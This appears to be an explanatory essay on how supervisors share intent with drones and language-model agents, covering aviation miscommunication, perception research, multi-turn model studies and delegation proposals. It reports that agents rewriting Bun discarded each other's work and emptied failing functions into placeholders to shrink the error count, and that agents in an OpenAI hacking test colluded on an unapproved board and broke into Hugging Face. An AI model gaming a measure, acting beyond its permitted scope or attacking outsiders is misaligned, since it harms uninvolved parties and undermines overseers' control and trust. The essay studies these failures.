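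The third exchange took place about a minute and a half before impact. The captain gave a position that should have put Tulua behind him, yet asked whether he should go there. The controller later told investigators that the request made no sense to him. His English was limited outside standard aviation phrases, so he repeated the clearance and asked how far away the plane was. He said he would have told Spanish-speaking pilots that their request was illogical.

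He said this in his second interview, after reporting no language difficulties in the first. Aeronautica Civil concluded that he had not contributed to the accident, but it was not fully independent, because it also issued the rules that Colombian controllers worked under.

An earlier request for the aircraft's position helped more. It apparently drew the crew's attention to the navigation display, as the FAA describes, and prompted the first officer to voice his confusion. More than two and a half minutes before impact, he asked where they were. The pilots discovered that their understanding of the situation was wrong, but they kept to the plan that depended on it. They turned back towards the runway and continued to descend, and by then there were mountains in the way.

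### Why people read reports to fit

Aeronautica Civil found no evidence that either pilot reconsidered the new runway after accepting it. Its report cites research on how people, especially under stress, seek evidence for their first explanation and overlook evidence against it. The report also notes that the pilots were very busy, so bias may not be the whole explanation.

Laboratory experiments better separate the effects of expectation and distraction. In 1949, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to 28 students who had no other work to distract them. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. The students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 milliseconds to recognise an altered one. At shorter exposures, many of them confidently mistook altered cards for normal ones, so expectation was enough to distort what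 they saw.

An early wrong guess can make later evidence harder to interpret. In 1964, Bruner and Mary Potter showed people pictures that slowly came into focus, stopping at the same point for everyone. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. The first group had probably formed early guesses that were hard to drop. A supervisor who starts from a garbled report may similarly need clearer evidence than a colleague who arrives later, although the experiment tested pictures rather than reports.

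Very short replies let people supply the meaning themselves. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor's answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they assumed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper reason.

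Klein and colleagues describe how a one-word reply supported the wrong explanation in a flight simulation. The instruments indicated a fuel leak from one wing, but the crew suspected a faulty gauge. A real leak would have unbalanced the aircraft, so the captain asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" He answered "No", and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. The aircraft was in fact handling badly, but the first officer assumed that the others knew about the leak. He meant only that he could keep the aircraft level. This example of fixation comes from a single crew, so it does not show how common the problem is.

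Pilots sometimes carry on with a plan that conditions no longer support, which researchers call plan continuation. In a 2001 experiment, Juliana Goh and Douglas Wiegmann had 32 pilots fly a simulated cross-country trip by sight. When the weather deteriorated, about two thirds of them flew on into it. Those who continued had judged the visibility less accurately and rated their own skill more highly than those who did not. So some of them may have continued because they thought the plan was still safe, and a supervisor could not correct that by reminding them to be flexible. Every pilot had a destination, so the experiment can't show how much the plan itself contributed.

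Having a plan doesn't always stop people from adapting. In the play-calling experiment by Shaw, Miller and their colleagues, participants who could switch from the plays to manual control coped best with an unexpected event.

### Is a plan enough to explain what someone is doing?

Suchman's objection is more fundamental than the one based on accidents. She argues that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it. She compares plans to maps, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. A plan can likewise be short because whoever carries it out can look at the circumstances and work out what it requires.

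If Suchman is right, a supervisor who has only the plan is like someone following a hike on a map at home, who knows the route but not how the hiker is adapting it to the ground. Suchman also points out that a description of intent covers an indefinite range of actions. For example, "searching the west slope" describes both a drone that is looking under every tree and one that is photographing cloud.

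Miller can accept most of this, since he sees a plan as useful for interpreting reports, which also makes it a resource in Suchman's sense. The supervisor at home is still better off with the map, provided that the hiker calls when he leaves the marked path.

The objection is still a good reason not to move too much of the explanation to before the flight. Suchman holds that understanding depends on repairing misunderstandings, and a supervisor with a poor link has few chances to do that. A briefing can reduce the number of repairs the supervisor needs to make, but it can't resolve misunderstandings that arise afterwards. The disagreement is therefore about how many misunderstandings people can foresee. A researcher could measure this by recording every clarification during a set of missions and asking which ones a briefing could have settled.

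### Should delegation organise the work at all?

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues instead think designers should first ask how people and machines depend on one another, and only then who should have authority over what. Their paper *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (2011) treats this interdependence as a critical factor in designing any system of people and software agents. A companion article, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), argues that ranking machines by level of autonomy is insufficient, largely because it doesn't account for these dependencies.

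Slides from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC, 2017) list three sources of design requirements. Observability means that each party can see what the other is doing, predictability that each can anticipate what the other will do, and directability that each can change the other's course. An intent frame provides strong predictability but may provide weak observability, because it is meant to reduce the number of reports.

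When a team does well with few messages, a designer might wrongly credit the shared plan, when in fact the people are making up for a machine that doesn't communicate. According to *How to make automated systems team players*, many combinations of people and automation perform adequately only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with such machines.

Miller's framework can partly accommodate the objection. A supervisor can require approval for particular steps, negotiate a plan and change it later, so communication can continue after the first order. But the supervisor still gives the orders, and the subordinate's main duty is to report when it can't comply. Johnson and colleagues would have a designer ask what the supervisor and the drone need from each other at every stage.

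The right approach to a task depends on how often one party must base its next step on the other's last one. Klein and colleagues distinguish joint activity from work done in parallel, such as two researchers each writing half a paper and then combining the halves. A drone searching an empty valley alone is close to parallel work, and a plan with occasional reports may be enough. If the drone guides a rescue team across a snowfield, each step the team takes changes what the drone should look at next. A supervisor who used the valley search's reporting rules for the rescue would cut messages that the team needs.

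### What do the remedies cost?

Every remedy adds back some of the communication that the frame was meant to save. The following figures are invented to show how the times compare. Suppose that, without a plan, the supervisor and the drone would exchange 20 messages of 15 seconds each during a one-hour flight, or 300 seconds in all. With a plan, the drone sends two 5-second reports, which saves 290 seconds.

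| Remedy | Extra time | Share of the saving given up | Faults it can expose | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back one order changed in flight | 10 s | 3% | A lost or misheard order | Two meanings for the same words |
| Briefing the plan back before take-off | 180 s | 62%, but none of it in flight | Two meanings, some unstated rules | Changes after take-off |
| Five scheduled check-ins | 25 s | 9% | A dead link, a stale plan | Anything "on schedule" can cover |
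| Position and reason added to both reports | 20 s | 7% | Two meanings, outdated reasons | A mistake in the information both sides share |

Reading back takes little effort but, as at Cali, it can confirm that the words match without confirming that both sides mean the same thing by them. Klein and colleagues doubt that more detailed read-backs work much better. They accept that Veronica might have exposed the problem by naming the exact file she had sent, but they think she would have given that detail only if she was unsure what Gary wanted, and then she would have asked him. In their view, Gary could best have avoided the problem by explaining that he wanted Dave to run the same programme in Vienna. That is an argument for stating intent more fully, so it supports Miller even though it comes from a case of failure.

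Briefing back takes the most time in this example, but if a minute in flight is worth three minutes beforehand, the time spent is equivalent to about 21 per cent of the time saved, rather than 62 per cent. The supervisor should also ask about awkward cases ("What if cloud covers the slope?"), because hearing the plan recited is not enough, as with Shattuck and Woods's battalions.

Short check-ins take little time, but a drone that sends only "on schedule" every ten minutes has confirmed little more than a working link. If all five check-ins and the two other reports included a position and a reason, the extra time would be 95 seconds, and the supervisor would still keep two thirds of her saving. She should choose the times carefully, because interruptions also cause errors. Klein and colleagues cite research on accidents in which pilots left out critical steps after controllers asked them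 for information in the middle of a checklist.

Adding a position or a reason to a report lets the receiver compare it with the rest of the report. "Hut checked" could refer to either hut, but "hut checked, 2,100 metres" can't refer to a hut by the lake if the lake is at 1,600 metres. The supervisor can ask for this detail only when a name could refer to two things or a step is hard to undo. American Airlines required its pilots to check coordinates in such cases.

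None of this helps much if the hiker is in the next valley, because the supervisor and the drone would go on confirming each other's mistake. She needs evidence that doesn't come from the plan, such as the hiker's phone records or a colleague who wasn't part of the briefing and asks why everyone is searching there. Involving a colleague takes some of that person's time, but none of the time she saved on the link.

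## Do people and language-model agents share an intent frame?

A drone that searches valleys can use only its map, its plays and its supervisor's instructions. A language-model agent can act on an ordinary sentence, and its training included a great deal of text about how people do their jobs. This makes it easier to delegate to, but harder for the supervisor to know what she and the agent have in common.

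### What takes the place of a play?

Suppose a programmer at a museum asks an agent to make the ticket page load faster, and then goes to a meeting. Five things can tell the agent what she wants:

| Part of the frame | At the museum | Can she read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Make the ticket page load faster" | Yes |
| Standing instruction file | "Never change the prices" | Yes |
| Approved plan | Shrink the photographs, then load the calendar last | Yes |
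| Test suite | A check that two adult tickets still cost £24 | Yes |
| Conventions learned in training | Don't delete visitors' bookings to save time | No |

The agent's software adds the instruction file to every task, so she writes those rules only once. A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether the code still works. It lets a computer check the code against part of her intent, so she only has to hear about the tests that fail.

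The last row covers much of what Miller's backplane provides. The designers of play-calling software could list everything in a play, and an operator could look up what "Ground Attack" included. Nobody can write such a list for a language model. The programmer can ask the agent whether it would ever delete bookings, but may get a different answer next time.

A person and an agent can understand the same familiar phrase differently without noticing. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. A supervisor who wants only a draft may not think to say so, because the phrase seems clear to her.

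*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) listed twelve such problems when agents were much less capable. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has achieved the goal. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, her preferences, and what to do differently next time. The other four are more general: helping the user check the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions still matter.

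Bansal and colleagues treated all twelve as problems of building common ground. By this they meant that the user's and the agent's expectations should match in practice, and they did not claim that agents understand as people do. They based the list on earlier research and their own experience of building agents, so it identifies possible problems but doesn't measure how often they occur. They also argued that, besides stating a goal, the user has to be able to check that the agent has interpreted it correctly.

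### Telling the model everything at once

Miller wants supervisors to settle their intent before a task because that is when they have time. Language models do worse work when they receive the intent piece by piece, which is another reason to settle it beforehand.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into parts. One instruction asked how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs if he made 20 an hour and two melted every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked only how long it would be before he was ready for the snowball fight, then supplied the details over later turns. Fifteen models attempted the tasks ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

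Laban and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 90 to 65 per cent. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested. The scores for captions and summaries measure quality out of 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Original instruction | All the pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97 | 89 | 73 |
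| Query a database | 93 | 87 | 46 |
| Call software tools | 95 | 99 | 63 |
| Solve an arithmetic problem | 92 | 90 | 71 |
| Write a caption for a table | 55 | 54 | 29 |
| Summarise documents | 27 | 27 | 13 |

The middle column shows that splitting the instructions lost little information. Across all the models, scores with the list averaged 95 per cent of those with the original instruction. The models did much worse only when the pieces arrived one at a time, and even two turns were enough to lower their scores.

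Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best runs with its worst (the 90th and 10th percentiles of its scores). When the pieces of the instruction arrived over several turns, the best runs scored 16 per cent lower on average, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points. A supervisor who gets one good result from such a conversation therefore can't rely on getting another.

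The models often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when new information arrived. Similarly, Bruner and Potter's participants found a picture harder to recognise if they had first seen it very blurred.

Partners describing tangram figures needed fewer words to understand each other the longer they talked, but the models did worse when an instruction was spread over several turns. Restating everything at the end only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when it received one piece of the instruction per turn, 77 when the pieces were also restated at the end, and 93 when it had the full instruction from the start. This suggests that a supervisor who has talked a task through with an agent should have the outcome written into one document and start a new session with it.

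The experiment is limited evidence about intent frames. The user was a program that always supplied all the necessary information in the end, and Laban and colleagues think real conversations would probably go worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the loss may differ for current ones. The experiment also measured only the models' answers, not whether people who stated everything at once understood the models better afterwards.

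### Who asks the questions?

An agent could make up for an incomplete request by asking about it, but models have seldom done so. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) analyses conversations between people and language models. People were three times as likely as the models to clarify something and 16 times as likely to make a follow-up request. The study also collected about 1,800 tasks from real conversations in which a model should sometimes ask a question and sometimes just proceed. Most of the leading models tested on these tasks did poorly.

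In these conversations, the person had the goal and the model's job was to help, so the person had more to clarify and request. The ratios therefore don't show that a human assistant would have asked three times as many questions. A fairer comparison would give human assistants and models the same unclear requests.

Still, a supervisor should infer less from the silence of a subordinate who seldom asks questions. Suppose that 30 per cent of her requests are unclear, and that a colleague asks about 60 per cent of those and an agent about 20 per cent. Neither asks about clear requests. If the colleague starts work without asking, the chance that the request was clear rises from 70 to 85 per cent, but if the agent does, it rises only to 74 per cent.

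More capable models don't necessarily check more often, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Rewriting Bun

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner delegated a very large task to agents with a carefully written frame. He had created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the programming language Zig, and its users kept running into errors in how it managed memory. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that catches many such errors before the program runs. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. The agents took 11 days, and at times 64 of them worked at once. They used about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed and corrected it.

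Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and made the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5. So he has an interest in the project looking successful, although he describes several failures.

Before the agents translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig code in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data and recorded this in a table for later agents. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them too. He tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448.

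Unlike many supervisors, he also had an old program that showed what the new one should do, and a test suite of about a million checks that worked whatever language Bun was written in. He could therefore define success as matching the old program's behaviour and have a computer check most of it.

Sumner saw the agents' progress largely as lists of what was still wrong. At one stage, the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the workflow divided them among the agents. Later, the lists contained failing tests, and the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. This is reporting by exception with a useful safeguard, because the reports came from the compiler and the tests rather than from the agents themselves.

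The agents still broke rules that a human programmer would probably have assumed:

| Rule the agents broke | What they did | What Sumner changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave other people's work alone | Ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes | Banned those commands |
| Make the code work, as well as compile | Replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders | Told reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long justifications |
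| Leave the computer enough memory and disk space | Ran tests that used up its resources | Had the operating system limit memory and processor use |

In the second failure, Sumner had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and a function still compiles when its contents are replaced with a placeholder. The list of errors would have shrunk whether the agents repaired functions or emptied them, so a supervisor who looked only at the list would have seen normal progress. In the third, changing the instructions wasn't enough, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times even after Sumner had set limits.

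Sumner deliberately showed the reviewers a proposed change without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they found code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice. Similarly, a colleague who missed the briefing can help a search team because she hasn't already accepted its assumptions.

The three hours of discussion come to about seven seconds per file, so the porting guide took little time for the amount of work it directed. But Sumner also spent most of the 11 days reading output and changing instructions, so the guide did not free him to do something else. Nobody tried the same translation without the guide, so it is unclear how much it helped, and the test suite alone might have been enough.

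There is some outside evidence that the result works. Sumner says that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026), a software developer, found a version of Bun that had not yet been fully released inside his own copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code uses the Rust version, but it doesn't show whether that version has fewer errors.

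### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents pursued a goal far beyond the limits their supervisors intended. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

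A human security tester would assume that a hacking test didn't give her permission to attack a real company, just as Miller's football players know without being told that they mustn't shoot anyone. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the agents' behaviour, since models learn from plenty of text that treats such break-ins as crimes. But a shared frame also requires the subordinate to treat what it has learned as a limit on its own actions. A supervisor can't safely assume that an agent that can state the rule will follow it.

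The agents exchanged nearly 60 messages and files each, so they had ample opportunity to build common ground with one another. Their supervisors did not share that common ground, and reporting by exception failed to alert OpenAI promptly to the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

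In both cases, agents worked towards a measure of success in a way that did not serve the purpose behind it. The measure was the number of compiler errors for Bun and the score for the hacking test. Sumner was reading the agents' output and could correct their instructions within hours. The damage also stayed on machines he controlled, whereas the hacking agents harmed a company that had no part in delegating the task.

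OpenAI's own figures suggest that people still have to supervise long agent tasks, even successful ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't distinguish interventions that clarified the intent from those that corrected a mistake or granted permission. To estimate how many interventions a better briefing could prevent, OpenAI would have to record the reason for each one.

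### Proposals for stating intent

Several researchers have proposed more systematic ways to tell agents what to do. The proposals are conceptual, and none includes an experiment comparing it with an ordinary request.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that the two sides agree before work starts on the agent's role, resources, authority and how often it will report. Most of this is close to Miller. The paper's main addition is "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and otherwise dividing it until every part can be checked that way. "Translate this file so that its tests pass" would qualify as it stands, but it is hard to see how "Make the museum's website more welcoming" could be divided into parts that would.

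Tomašev and colleagues also consider agents that delegate to other agents. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding can pass all the way down. If each handover preserves the original intent 95 per cent of the time, three handovers preserve it about 86 per cent of the time and ten preserve it about 60 per cent. They therefore propose that agents question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. Each question takes the supervisor's time, and they acknowledge that for short, routine tasks the overhead of the whole procedure may outweigh the value of the task.

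Armesto and Kolb propose "intent compilation", in which software would turn a request into four written "contracts" and point out anything still missing. Their example request is "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

| Contract | Question it answers | For the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What exactly is the task? | Arrive before the meeting, in the same cabin class |
| Evidentiary | What information may the agent use? | The current travel policy, and flight availability less than 15 minutes old |
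| Procedural | How may it do the work? | Check the policy, compare fares, then hold a seat |
| Institutional | What may it do without approval? | Rebook domestic trips if the extra fare is below a set limit |

Actions that satisfy all four contracts form the "delegation envelope", within which the agent may act alone. When the agent can't be certain, it may act only if the probability that all four are satisfied is high enough, and the required probability rises with the harm a mistake could do. If an agent is 97 per cent sure that an action satisfies each contract, and the contracts are independent, it is only about 89 per cent sure of all four. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, it would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each.

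Armesto and Kolb add that steps can be acceptable separately but forbidden together. A company may let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. An agent that checked each step separately would miss the violation.

They predict that clearer contracts will help more than extra computing time when a request leaves important things open, and less when it doesn't. They outline an experiment to test this but say they report no new empirical evaluation. Both are executives at a company that develops agent systems.

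A simpler proposal is to have the agent show how it has interpreted the task. *From Task to Intentionality Automation* (Simões-Marques, 2026) recommends checkpoints where a person approves the agent's sub-goals before it acts on them. The museum's programmer could then see "remove the calendar" among the sub-goals and object. But the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted flawed plans as readily as correct ones, so people may not notice what is wrong with an interpretation even when the agent shows it to them.

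### Can we measure how efficiently someone delegates?

Horsley (2025), in *Mind the semantic gap*, proposes a thought experiment called the Game of Delegation. An agent plays a card game with its supervisor's money. The cards and the scoring rules are random, and only the supervisor can read the rules. Before the game, she has an "explain window" to tell the agent how she wants it to play. The window is much too short to cover all the rules, so she has to choose what matters most. Once play begins, she can only watch.

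Horsley measures how much each of the agent's moves surprises her. He divides the move's surprisal, −log p, by the entropy of her predictions at that point, so that she isn't penalised for being unsure when many moves were reasonable. The final score is

E = K + W,

where K is the average of these ratios over the game and W is the share of the explain window that she used. A lower score means more efficient delegation.

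Suppose that on every turn she gives one move a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. The likely move scores about 0.38 and any other about 2.45. If she uses half the window and the agent makes nine likely moves and one unlikely one, K is about 0.59 and E is about 1.09. If she uses the whole window and the agent makes ten likely moves, K falls to 0.38 but E rises to 1.38.

By this measure, the longer briefing is worse, even though it removed every unlikely move. Whether that is right depends on the stakes. A minute of explanation may be too much for a game played for pennies but very little for an agent with access to a company's bank account. The formula would need to weight the harm from surprises relative to the time spent explaining.

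Surprise also isn't the same as failure. Horsley notes that the agent may find a better way to play than its supervisor had in mind, and the supervisor may also correctly predict a bad move. But the measure captures how well the supervisor can anticipate the agent, which most of the play-calling experiments missed. A researcher could have people play the game with current agents, vary the size of the window, and record each supervisor's predictions before every move. If the predictions improved with a larger window, that would be direct evidence that stating intent makes an agent easier to anticipate.
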